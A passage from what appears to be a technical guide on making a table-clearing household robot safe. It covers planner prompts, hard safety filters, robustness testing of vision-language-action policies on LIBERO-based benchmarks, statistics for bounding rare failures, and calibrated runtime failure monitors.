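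### Which facts to supply and which to withhold

The planner needs facts that change which action is safe. It rarely needs to know why. Builders can often replace a description of a person with the practical requirement that follows from it:

| What the family tells the installer | What goes in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Ben is allergic to nuts | "Do not give Ben food that contains nuts." |
| Grandmother keeps her pills in a blue case | "The blue case holds medicine. If a child can reach it, alert an adult." |
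| Grandfather is deaf | "Flash the light before moving. Do not rely on spoken warnings." |
| An aunt uses a walking frame after a stroke | "Keep the walking frame within her reach." |
| The family's religion requires separate dishes for meat and milk | "Blue-rimmed dishes go in the top rack, and white ones in the bottom." |
| The family's nationality or income | Nothing |

Leaving personal details out of the prompt doesn't hide everything, because the cameras still show who is in the room. To check for bias, the builders can run the same scene with different people and different descriptions and compare the robot's plans. If Ben asks for a snack, the plan should change when the prompt mentions a nut allergy, but not when only his nationality changes.

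Facts also go out of date. A toddler who couldn't reach the table last year may reach it now, so an adult should review the list regularly and whenever someone moves in.

### Settling conflicts between rules

In the Asimov story that introduced the Three Laws, a robot is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place. It has to both obey the order and protect itself, so it ends up circling the fuel. A kitchen robot could face a similar conflict over the blue case at the edge of the table if one rule requires it to leave everything but the dishes where it is and another requires it to keep medicine away from children.

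Sermanet and colleagues tried to avoid conflicts when they merged rules, but they left a fuller method for detecting and resolving them to future work. For now, builders have to settle foreseeable conflicts themselves. They can rank the rules so that preventing injury to people comes first, preventing damage to property second and completing the task last. A request from a family member shouldn't change that order.

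An order of priority isn't always enough, because moving the medicine and leaving it may both carry some risk. In most such cases the robot can stop and alert an adult, as the specification requires outside the domain. A language model can generate awkward cases before deployment, as in the amendment process, but a person should approve each change.

To keep this manageable, the builders could start with ten or twenty rules. They could test these on staged scenes from real kitchens, including many safe ones, to count needless stops as well as missed hazards.

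### Limits that must not depend on a prompt

The illustrative specification allows the robot to miss one in 1,000 exits from its domain. The best model that Jindal and colleagues tested broke stated physical limits in 38.6% of cases. These figures measure different things, but the gap is far too large to close by rewording a prompt.

Builders should therefore enforce limits on speed, force, reach and distance from people with a safety filter that runs outside both the planner and the action model and uses suitable sensors. A locked drawer keeps knives away from the robot whatever the prompt contains. The planner may request a lower speed or a wider distance, but it shouldn't be able to relax either limit.

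Stopping for people needs the same treatment, even though planners are getting better at it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this ability in Gemini Robotics 1.5 as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A separate detector can have its own biases. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which person detectors missed children, women and darker-skinned people more often than others. Builders should measure how often the detector misses people in each of these groups, and add a sensor that doesn't need to recognise a person, such as one that stops the arm when anything enters its path.

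## Testing the robot under changed conditions

The kitchen robot now has a trained policy, a planner with household rules, and a safety filter that runs outside both. Before any family uses it, the builders need to find out which changes in a kitchen make it fail and how often it would fail in ordinary use. The same rollouts rarely serve both purposes, because a search for weak points should concentrate on difficult conditions, while an estimate of the failure rate has to reflect how often families meet each condition.

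### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the robot loads 18 of 20 cups in the builders' kitchen and 11 of 20 in a family's. The family has dimmer lights, a higher table and heavier cups, and nobody can tell from the scores which of these caused the trouble. A more useful test has five steps:

1. Set up a scene, run the robot under normal conditions, and record the result as a control.
2. Restore the same scene, change one factor, and run the robot again.
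3. Repeat the changed run at several strengths, such as slightly, moderately and very dim light.
4. Do all of this for many starting scenes.
5. Combine the factors that tend to occur together in use.

A simulator can restore a scene exactly and give the policy the same random numbers in each run. Without the same numbers, a policy such as π0.7 may act differently in two identical scenes. In a real kitchen, testers can mark the objects' positions with tape. They should mix control runs with changed runs, so that fading daylight or a warming motor affects both kinds of run equally. If they are comparing two policies, the person scoring shouldn't know which one is running, a precaution that Toyota's researchers took.

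The policy has to succeed fairly often in the control condition, because if it nearly always fails there, changed conditions can't lower its success rate much. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy called GR00T N1.5 on 16 long household tasks in simulation. The researchers kept only the four tasks that it completed in at least 12 of 20 normal rollouts. Two other policies completed just one and two of 40 normal rollouts, so the researchers didn't test them further.

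The number of tests in step 5 grows quickly. Seven factors at three strengths each make 21 single changes, but 16,384 combinations if each factor can also stay normal. The builders might test dim light together with clutter, since both are common after dinner, and skip most of the other combinations.

### Camera angle and starting pose

LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, has become too easy to separate good policies from fragile ones. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied seven kinds of change to LIBERO's tasks and tested ten vision-language-action models, several of them variants of OpenVLA. The table gives the average drop in success rate across all ten models, calculated from the published results, and the success rates of two of the better-known ones.

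| What changed | Average drop (percentage points) | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Position or angle of the outside camera | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image quality, such as blur or fog | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Clutter, or a target in a new place | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% |
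| Background and table texture | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but some moved the camera by up to 75 degrees, which an installer would notice. The result for starting pose is more worrying for a household robot, because its arm begins each movement wherever the last one ended.

A camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one succeeded in only 16.8% of rollouts when the outside camera's view changed. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera's picture, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43–67% of rollouts. When they blacked out both cameras' pictures, the success rate fell almost to zero.

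It was also informative to test two layout changes separately. Adding clutter barely affected five of the models, but moving the target object made performance drop sharply, which suggests that the models had partly learned where to reach instead of what to reach for. A builder who tested only with clutter would have missed this weakness.

Changes can also make each other worse. If two changes act independently, the success rate with both should be roughly

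success with both ≈ (success with the first × success with the second) / success with neither

If two changes affect a robot independently, and it succeeds 97% of the time normally and 80% of the time under either change alone, it should succeed about 66% of the time under both. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each single change and each pair, and its success rate under pairs was consistently lower than it would be if the effects were independent. A builder therefore can't work out the effect of an untested combination by multiplying the effects of the individual changes.

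### When the instruction makes no difference

The small drop for new wording could mean that the robot understands rephrased instructions, or that it ignores instructions altogether. To separate these explanations, Fei and colleagues gave models a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of ten tasks, which involved picking up a particular object, and clearly worse only on the group of long tasks.

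In the next test, the instruction named a different object in the same scene, and success fell nearly to zero. In one rollout, the instruction named the butter, but the arm picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training. Changing the instruction is an easy way to detect this familiar shortcut, in which the robot chooses its action based on the scene rather than the instruction.

The researchers' conclusion that models tend to ignore language completely is too strong, even for OpenVLA-OFT. Its performance drop on long tasks shows that the instruction has some influence there. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also added irrelevant clauses to the correct instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell almost to zero, which could not have happened if the model ignored the text. The model seems to tolerate a missing or reworded instruction on some tasks but fail when the text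 is longer or more confusing.

The kitchen robot's builders should test it in each scene with the normal instruction, a reworded one, a blank one and one that names a different object. When the instruction is blank, the robot should wait or ask what to do. If it clears the table anyway, it fails the test, even if it does the job well.

### Disturbances between the camera and the motors

LIBERO-MOR extends the same approach to the robot's sense of its own position and to the commands it sends. Chen and colleagues applied 22 disturbances at three strengths to 40 LIBERO tasks, with five starting conditions per task. This gave 13,200 disturbed rollouts per model, each with a matching control. The seven models succeeded in 79–97% of normal rollouts and 40–63% of disturbed ones.

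To compare models with different normal scores, the researchers divided disturbed success by normal success. A model that falls from 90% to 45% keeps half of its success. These are the averages for eight of the disturbances:

| Disturbance | Mildest and strongest settings | Success kept | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the image covered | 10%; 40% of the image | 32.7% | 22.8–44.2% |
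| Errors in the reported hand position | Typically 1 cm and 5°; 5 cm and 15° | 39.1% | 29.3–50.7% |
| Motion blur | Slight; heavy | 45.9% | 2.3–68.6% |
| Delayed commands | 1 step; 5 steps | 47.7% | 42.3–58.8% |
| Irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 1; 3 | 48.5% | 0.4–71.7% |
| Changed mass and friction | Up to 1.25 times; up to 2 times | 69.7% | – |
| Dropped commands | 5%; 20% | 70.2% | – |
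| Extra objects in the scene | 1; 5 | 78.0% | – |

Delay hurt every model, and longer delays hurt more. With a delay of five steps, the models kept only 16–45% of their normal success. Five steps last a tenth of a second on a robot running at 50 commands a second, or a quarter of a second at 20. A builder who plans to run the policy on a remote computer should measure the delay on an ordinary home network and test the policy at both the average and the worst delays.

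Differences between models matter as much as the averages. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of normal rollouts, but GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 57.4% of disturbed ones and AVA-VLA in 49.7%. Under motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its success at the mildest setting and 2.2% at the strongest, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68% throughout. A single average would not show the blur level at which OpenVLA-OFT stops being usable.

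Which disturbances do the most damage depends partly on how strong the testers make each one. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models under 17 disturbances on LIBERO and concluded that errors in the robot's actions do the most damage. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, models coped better with disturbed actions than with disturbed images, instructions or position readings. Both findings can be right, because there is no natural way to match a degree of blur with a degree of motor error. The builders should base the strengths on measurements in real homes, such as how much of the lens a greasy fingerprint covers.

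### Where long tasks go wrong

Clearing a kitchen takes many steps, so recording only that the robot failed doesn't show how far it got. Wang and colleagues divided each of their four long tasks into two or three milestones, such as an object reaching the sink, and the simulator recorded which ones the robot reached. They ran each task from 20 starting scenes under normal conditions and under each of 12 changed conditions, for 1,040 rollouts in all.

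On average, GR00T N1.5 completed 73.8% of normal rollouts. Changes in lighting had little effect on the average. When the robot started about 10 cm and 10 degrees away from its usual position, its success rate fell by 26 percentage points. As images became more blurred, the rate fell to 55%, then 22.5%, then zero.

Turning the outside camera by up to six degrees and applying the mildest blur each reduced success by 18.8 points. In scenes where the robot normally succeeded but failed after the change, 19% of failures with the turned camera and 36% with the mildest blur came before the first milestone. With the strongest blur, all of them did. Early failures suggest that the robot can't find the object, while later ones may mean it needs more recordings of a particular step.

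The milestones have limits. Once the robot reaches one, the software counts it permanently, even if a bowl later falls out of the cabinet. The first missed milestone also isn't necessarily where the problem began, since a poor grip at the table may not cause a failure until the robot is at the sink.

The matched runs revealed something else that averages conceal. Turning the camera by up to two degrees left the success rate exactly where it was, but eight of the 80 scenes had a different outcome. Four successes became failures and four failures became successes:

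drop in success = (successes that became failures − failures that became successes) / number of pairs

A family wouldn't experience this as no change, because the robot might stop managing their pans and start managing somebody else's.

### How much a little adaptation recovers

The models may not have to relearn their tasks to recover from these drops. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* that a new camera view mainly disrupts the part of the model that processes images, while the part that chooses movements still works. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 48.5% of simulated rollouts from new views. The researchers then gave it one demonstration of each task from the new view and adjusted only how it handled images.

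In their simplest version, the model's image network describes each patch of a picture with 2,048 numbers, F, and training finds one multiplier and one offset for each:

adjusted F = (1 + γ) × F + β

Adding 4,096 new values while keeping the rest of the model fixed raised success to 87.1%. A version that used 4.7 million new values to make small changes inside the image network reached 90.8%, about the same as adapting the whole model with 467 million.

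This is strong evidence that the models have not merely memorised movements for one fixed picture. It also suggests a practical routine for the kitchen robot, in which the installer records one demonstration of each skill after fitting the cameras. But if a child later knocks a camera, the robot will keep using a model that isn't adapted to the new view until somebody notices the change. Adaptation also works only if the right action stays the same, as it does when a camera moves but not when a pan is hot. Li and colleagues report consistent success on five tasks with a real arm, but give no success rates for those tests.

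Retraining on varied data can also help, within limits. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 simulated recordings with changed conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera views, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. The researchers had made the recordings by replaying old movements in altered scenes, so the training data included no new starting poses.

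The gain for camera views may also be narrower than it looks, because the training views were only five degrees away from the test views. Li and colleagues took a model trained on the LIBERO-Plus data and tested it on a separate set of views. It succeeded in 65.2% of rollouts, and in 42.1% when the camera had moved furthest. Builders who retrain on the failures that a test reveals need a new test afterwards, under conditions not used for training.

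Guo and colleagues trained π0 to give the same actions when its inputs were disturbed and to tolerate small errors in those actions. Its average success rate under their 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, with almost no loss under normal conditions. Success rose by about 17 percentage points for disturbed inputs and eight for disturbed movements. Even then, the robot succeeded in only 41% of rollouts when an outside force pushed it, and pushes are hard to rule out in a house with children and a dog.

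### Counting unsafe acts and safe stops

LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-MOR and RoboCasa-Shift count a rollout as a success if the objects end up in the right place, however dangerously the arm moves. A robot that stops because something covers its camera scores zero, the same as one that carries on and smashes a glass, although the kitchen specification requires the robot to stop outside the domain.

Testers should therefore record two things about each rollout: whether the robot did the right thing for that condition, and whether it did anything unsafe on the way. For a covered camera, the right thing is a safe stop. Suppose 50 ordinary rollouts turn out like this:

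| Result | No unsafe act | Unsafe act |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | 41 | 4 |
| Did not finish | 3 | 2 |

The robot finished 90% of the tasks but did something unsafe in six rollouts (12%). Four of those six counted as successes, so the success rate alone would hide them. Testers need to define unsafe acts before they start, such as contact with a person above a set force, a blade pointing at someone, or a hot pan within a child's reach. They can use foam knives and instrumented dummies, and they should run some rollouts with the safety filter on and others with it off. The rollouts without the filter show how often the policy relies on it.

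### What simulation can predict

Chen and colleagues ran 93,800 rollouts. If each rollout took one minute, including the time to reset the scene, a single real robot would need 65 days of non-stop running to complete them, so simulation is the obvious place to look for weak points.

Evidence that simulated scores match real ones is much weaker. None of the three benchmarks includes tests on a real robot, and Wang and colleagues say that nobody has yet confirmed whether the patterns they found hold on real robots. The Toyota study of pre-trained models tested both in simulation and on real arms, and found clearer gains in simulation.

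Guo and colleagues also tested in both settings. They fine-tuned each policy on 25 demonstrations per task for a real arm, and every policy succeeded in all of its undisturbed rollouts. Under real disturbances, such as a neon light, interference with the motors and badly transcribed speech, their robust version of π0 beat the best alternative by 65.6 points. It had also come first in simulation, but the simulation results greatly understated the difference, showing a lead of 14 points over the original π0. They also understated the effect of lighting, which lowered the original π0's score by under two points in simulation but was one of the causes of failure on the real arm.

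The comparison is imperfect because the simulated policies learned from far more demonstrations and faced different disturbances. The original π0's success rate under real disturbances rose from 37.5% to 65% when it learned from 100 demonstrations of one task instead of 25. Training data affects a policy's robustness, so one version's simulated score may be a poor guide to how robust another version is after learning from data collected in a family's kitchen.

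The builders can check the simulator by testing perhaps ten conditions both in simulation and on the real robot. If blur and delay are the two worst conditions in both, the simulator is useful for choosing what to test next. Converting its scores into a failure rate for real homes would require much closer agreement. Running a million simulated rollouts reduces the effect of chance but can't correct errors in the simulator.

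### How much 50 rollouts show

The robot in the example finished 45 of 50 tasks, but luck affects such a small sample. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with this result, is 78–97%. A robot with a true rate of 78% would finish 45 or more tasks in only 2.5% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 97% would finish 45 or fewer in only 2.5%. The robot's true failure rate could plausibly be one in 30 or one in five. Based on the six unsafe rollouts, the interval for the true rate of unsafe rollouts is about 5–24%.

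Testing with fewer rollouts can overstate a robot's success rate. In Wang and colleagues' screening, GR00T N1.5 rinsed a sink successfully in all of its first ten attempts but in only four of the next ten, so stopping after the first ten would have given a success rate of 100%.

Two policies can also look different by chance. If a second policy finishes 40 of 50 tasks, the interval for its success rate is about 66–90%, which overlaps heavily with the first policy's. Matched scenes make the comparison more precise because testers can focus on the scenes where the outcome changed. When Wang and colleagues turned the camera by up to six degrees, 21 successes became failures and six failures became successes. If turning the camera had no overall effect, each of those 27 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time. When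 the robot started about 2 cm out of place, the split was 14 to eight, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

Anyone who tests many conditions should also expect a few misleading results. With 22 separate 95% intervals, about one will miss the true value. A surprising result in one condition is worth checking with a second batch of rollouts before anybody redesigns the robot because of it.

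### Bounding rare failures

Serious harms should be so rare that a test never produces one. The absence of failures still provides some information. If a robot fails with probability p in each independent rollout, the chance of seeing no failure in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 rollouts without a failure, the builders can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 rollouts without a failure. A single failure in 300 rollouts raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

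The next table applies this to the illustrative kitchen specification. A fleet of 10,000 homes does 20,000 clearings a day.

| Harm | Tolerable rate | Clearings needed without one | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine in the bin or within a child's reach | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 days |
| Injury from a knife, glass or hot liquid | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5 months |
| Injury from the arm | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 4 years |

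A robot that exactly met the limit for arm injuries would hurt about three people on average during those four years, so it would pass only 5% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a robot must be several times safer than the specification requires. The evidence would come from families already using the robot.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this argument about self-driving cars in 2016. People in the United States drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death. By the same formula, self-driving cars would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years. If the company changed the software in the meantime, it would also have to justify counting the earlier miles. Test driving alone therefore can't establish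 that self-driving cars are safe before people start to use them, and the same is true of test runs for a robot that clears tables.

### Conditions that the test leaves out

The formula assumes that each rollout is an independent sample of the conditions in which families will use the robot, but three hundred rollouts with the same cups on the same table don't satisfy this. The collection plan sets aside eight kitchens for testing. If a feature of some kitchens, such as a glass table, always makes the robot fail, and the robot has no such failures in the eight test kitchens, we can conclude only that fewer than about 31% of homes have that feature. More rollouts in the same eight kitchens won't lower that figure.

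Rare conditions can also contribute a large share of the failures. Suppose 1% of clearings take place in conditions where the robot fails half the time, and in the rest it fails 1% of the time:

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50% = 1.49%

A test that covers only ordinary conditions gives a failure rate of 1% and misses a third of all failures. A random sample of 300 clearings would include only about three in the bad conditions. A better plan is to run 50 rollouts in those conditions, which would produce about 25 failures, and then weight the failure rate by how often the conditions occur.

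LIBERO-MOR gives all 22 disturbances equal weight, which is a fair way to compare models but doesn't reflect how often each one occurs in a particular home. To set more realistic weights, the builders could ask families to log how often the lights are off, the camera is dirty or a child comes to the table. They should report the result for each condition as well as the weighted total, because a household with a toddler who is often near the robot needs different weights from the average household. The weighted total will still leave out any condition that nobody thought of.

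### Breaking a rare harm into parts

Running thirty million clearings before launch is not feasible, but the specification already splits its limit on arm injuries into two limits. It allows the robot to miss a child in at most one of 1,000 encounters, and allows at most one in 1,000 of those misses to end in injury.

The builders can test these two limits separately. If the robot stops in all of 3,000 staged encounters with moving dummies, they can be 95% confident that it fails to stop in fewer than one in 1,000. If 3,000 deliberate collisions with an instrumented dummy never exceed a safe force, they can be equally confident in the limit on injuries. They could then be at least 90% confident that both limits hold. A few robots could finish all 6,000 trials in weeks.

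Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the test collisions resemble those that happen when the robot fails to detect someone. A toddler whose head barely reaches the table may be both the hardest person for the cameras to detect and the most likely to be hit in the face by the arm. The builders should therefore run the detection tests first, find the positions and heights at which the robot most often fails to detect people, and run the collision tests there.

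## Detecting unfamiliar situations and stopping safely

Testing shows the builders which conditions make the kitchen robot fail, but families will create conditions that nobody tested. The robot therefore needs a runtime monitor to detect trouble, and a safe way to respond when the monitor raises an alarm.

### From a score to a fallback

While the robot works, a monitor repeats these steps:

1. Compute a score from the latest data. A higher score means more reason to worry.
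2. Compare the score with a threshold that the builders chose in advance.
3. If the score is above the threshold, raise an alarm and cancel the rest of the current action chunk.
4. Hand control to a fallback, such as a programmed retreat or a person.

Builders can compute the score by training a second, much smaller network on the policy's features, which are the intermediate numbers the policy computes as it turns images into commands. The second network learns which patterns of features are associated with failure. Builders can also have the policy propose several action chunks for the same scene and compare them. If one reaches left around a glass and another reaches right, the policy has no consistent plan. Finally, builders can measure how much the camera image differs from the images in successful rollouts.

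Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use the features to estimate how much of the task remains. Their score is

score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − time elapsed / average duration)

If loading a cup usually takes 20 seconds, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If an estimated 0.8 of the task still remains then, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the robot is well behind. The method needs only successful rollouts for training, but it might miss a robot that loads the wrong object at a normal pace.

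Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed rollout a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Learning from failed rollouts

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor of the same name that learns from both successes and failures. People label each training rollout as a success or a failure, but they don't have to mark when it went wrong. In the simpler of two versions, a small network g turns the features e at each moment into a number, a function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the monitor adds up the results:

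score at time t = Σ σ(g(e)), over all moments up to t

Training pushes this total up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. The calculation takes less than a millisecond.

The researchers tested SAFE on three vision-language-action models. On a real arm, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and kept three tasks out of training. The AUROC was 0.87 on the training tasks and 0.64 on the three held-out tasks. In simulation the drop was smaller, from 0.81 to 0.78. The researchers suspect that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

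People watched videos of the failed rollouts and marked when they would have taken over, and SAFE often raised the alarm earlier. With the false-alarm rate set to 15%, it flagged 40% of one policy's simulated failures after just one time step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the monitor was probably detecting a difficult task or scene rather than a mistake. Such a warning is useful before the robot picks anything up, but it may interrupt attempts that would have succeeded.

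Anyone who repeats such a test should account for differences in rollout length. Many simulators end a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds but let failures run to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted seconds would appear to detect failures perfectly. SAFE avoided this in its simulated comparison by scoring every rollout of a task over the same length of time.

### Learning from successes alone

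Some robot failures, such as breaking glass, are undesirable to cause just to collect training data. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which trains only on successes. Its most consistent score comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful rollouts into random noise, Z, with a known distribution. The score is ‖Z‖², the sum of the squares of the numbers in Z. In one simulated task, an observation contains 274 numbers, so a familiar observation should in theory score about 274, while an unfamiliar one tends to score higher.

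Xu and colleagues tested several scores for detecting failures on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. 76% could mean detecting 57% of failures with 5% false alarms, or 90% with 38% false alarms. Both averages use whichever score performed best in each setting, which a builder wouldn't know beforehand.

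The better scores usually raised the alarm before an average successful rollout would have finished. STAC, an earlier method that measures how much consecutive action chunks disagree where they overlap in time, was slower. In a task where successful rollouts averaged 151 steps, STAC raised the alarm at step 352 on average. A threshold that varied during the task brought this average forward to step 119. STAC also needed 1.45 seconds per check to generate 256 proposals, compared with about 0.04 seconds for FAIL-Detect's score. A robot running at 50 commands a second would carry out over 70 commands in 1.45 seconds.

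Results for STAC vary widely. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that STAC detected 99% of erratic failures, in which a policy keeps changing its plan. STAC can miss a policy that consistently does the wrong thing, so the study adds a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. This model raised many false alarms when given a single image and far fewer when given video.

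### Different policies need different monitors

*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) compares monitors that examine only a policy's commands, using 450 simulated rollouts of three policies. VQ-BeT picks movements from a learned set. ACT, which Zhao and colleagues built for their low-cost robot, predicts movements in chunks. Diffusion Policy refines random numbers into a movement, much as π0.7 does. The table gives the AUROC of three signals.

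| Signal | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often commands reverse direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerkiness | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Number of speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

VQ-BeT's failures are jerky because it jumps between stored movements, whereas Diffusion Policy tends to fail smoothly. Speed violations are a poor indicator of failure in any of these policies, but a speed limit is still worth enforcing because it makes collisions gentler.

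The study reports no detection or false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold and no warning times. Each signal summarises a whole rollout, and a robot that has already failed may move back and forth until time runs out, so part of the signal may come after the failure, too late to be useful. ACT also performed a different task from the other two policies, so the effects of policy and task are hard to separate.

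### Calibrating the threshold

Split conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. Suppose the builders accept alarms in 5% of successful clearings:

1. Run the finished robot until it has completed 99 successful clearings. Keep these rollouts out of the training data for both the policy and the monitor.
2. Record the highest score that each clearing reached.
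3. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the 95th as the threshold. In general, with n rollouts and a target rate α, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the next successful clearing comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall at any of 100 positions among the other 99. Only five of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores.

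Step 2 uses the highest score because the monitor checks the robot many times in each rollout. If the builders instead set the threshold so that 5% of individual checks exceeded it, and the checks were independent, only 0.6% of rollouts with 100 checks would avoid a false alarm. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, set a threshold by individual steps. Their best monitor had an AUROC of 0.972 for picking out the steps just before a failure, but it raised an average of 3.32 alarms per rollout with unaltered images. Some of those alarms may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 such rollouts.

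SAFE and FAIL-Detect vary the threshold during the task. They use some of the successful rollouts to calculate the average score and normal spread at each moment, and the rest to set how far above the average a score may go.

### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that produced random scores would satisfy it but would flag only 5% of failures, the same rate as for successes.

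The guarantee also requires at least 19 calibration rollouts for a 5% false-alarm target. In some real-robot tests, Xu and colleagues had only 12 to 14 for the step that sets the threshold's width. With 14, the lowest false-alarm rate that can be guaranteed is one in 15, or 6.7%, even if the threshold is set at the highest recorded score. The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so even with 99 rollouts, the true rate for a particular threshold could plausibly be from about 2% to 10%.

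Changed conditions cause the most trouble for calibrated thresholds. If a family's dim kitchen raises the scores of successful clearings, those scores no longer come from the same distribution as the 99 in the calibration set, and the position argument fails. Xu and colleagues found that thresholds from normal conditions sometimes flagged most rollouts, including successful ones, when the robot started with a crumpled towel or got a green one after training with white and grey. The robot had probably succeeded more slowly and jerkily than usual. SAFE exceeded its target false-alarm rate on three of five benchmarks when researchers calibrated it on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones.

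Recalibrating in the new conditions helped Xu and colleagues, but it took 17 to 30 successful rollouts per setting. An installer could collect those in a family's kitchen over a week or two of supervised use. The builders would also have to recalibrate after every policy update, because new weights change the features and the robot's movements.

### Most alarms can be false

Suppose the robot fails in 2% of rollouts, and the monitor detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successes. In 1,000 rollouts there are 20 failures, of which it detects 18. It also flags 49 of the 980 successes:

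share of alarms that are true = 18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

A family that runs the robot twice a day would get about one alarm a week, and nearly three in four would be false. People may start to dismiss alarms without checking them. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8%.

If the policy improves, a larger share of alarms will be false. For example, if retraining cuts the failure rate to 0.5% and the monitor stays the same, only about 8% of alarms are true.

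A mild first response makes false alarms easier to accept. The robot can slow down and take new images, then call an adult only if the score stays high for a few seconds. Waiting leaves the adult less time to act, so this approach suits a poor grip on a plastic cup better than a knife near someone's hand.

### Unfamiliar does not mean failing

A monitor that measures novelty answers a different question from one that predicts failure. All four combinations can occur in a kitchen:

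| | Likely to succeed | Likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | The usual plate on the usual table | A full milk carton that looks like an empty one |
| Unfamiliar image | A new tablecloth | A greasy fingerprint over the lens |

One policy that Xu and colleagues tested cleaned up a spill in 76% of 50 rollouts with an unfamiliar green towel. If the robot had stopped whenever it detected something unfamiliar, most of the attempts it abandoned would have succeeded. The same rule could also miss failures in familiar conditions, such as the 43 that Mahato and Ren recorded with unaltered images.

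Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several monitors on 600 simulated rollouts of π0.5, half of which failed. For the last column, they trained each monitor on three of the six tasks and tested it on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible splits.

| Monitor | What it uses | AUROC, all tasks in training | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simpler version | Policy features, from successes and failures | 0.93 | 0.90 |
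| FAIL-Detect | Policy features, from successes | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| FAIL-Detect | Camera images, from successes | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| FIPER | Spread of proposed actions | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| STAC | Agreement between consecutive chunks | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The two novelty scores did well on familiar tasks but not on new ones, where successful attempts looked unfamiliar too. SAFE had learned to separate failures from successes, and most of that ability carried over to new tasks. But it did much worse on new tasks with a real arm, which is a reason not to rely on the 0.90 figure.

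The kitchen robot could use both kinds of score. It could slow down or ask before it starts if the scene is unfamiliar, and it should switch to a fallback if it detects signs of failure during a movement.

### Filters that constrain motion

A safety filter doesn't need to predict whether the task will succeed, because it only keeps each command within stated limits. A common design picks the permitted velocity u that is closest to the one the policy asked for:

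minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to closing speed ≤ γ(d − d_min)

Here d is the distance to the nearest person, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, and γ sets how early the arm slows down. With d_min = 0.3 metres and γ = 2 per second, the arm may approach a still hand at up to 1 metre per second when it is 0.8 metres away, but only at up to 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.4 metres away. At 0.3 metres it may not come any closer, though it can still move sideways or away. Engineers call d − d_min a control barrier function. If the hand is moving, the filter must also account for the hand's speed.

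ATACOM treats the permitted states as a surface and converts the policy's commands into movements along it. Gupta points out that these kinds of filters need a model of the robot's physics, access to the policy, or retraining.

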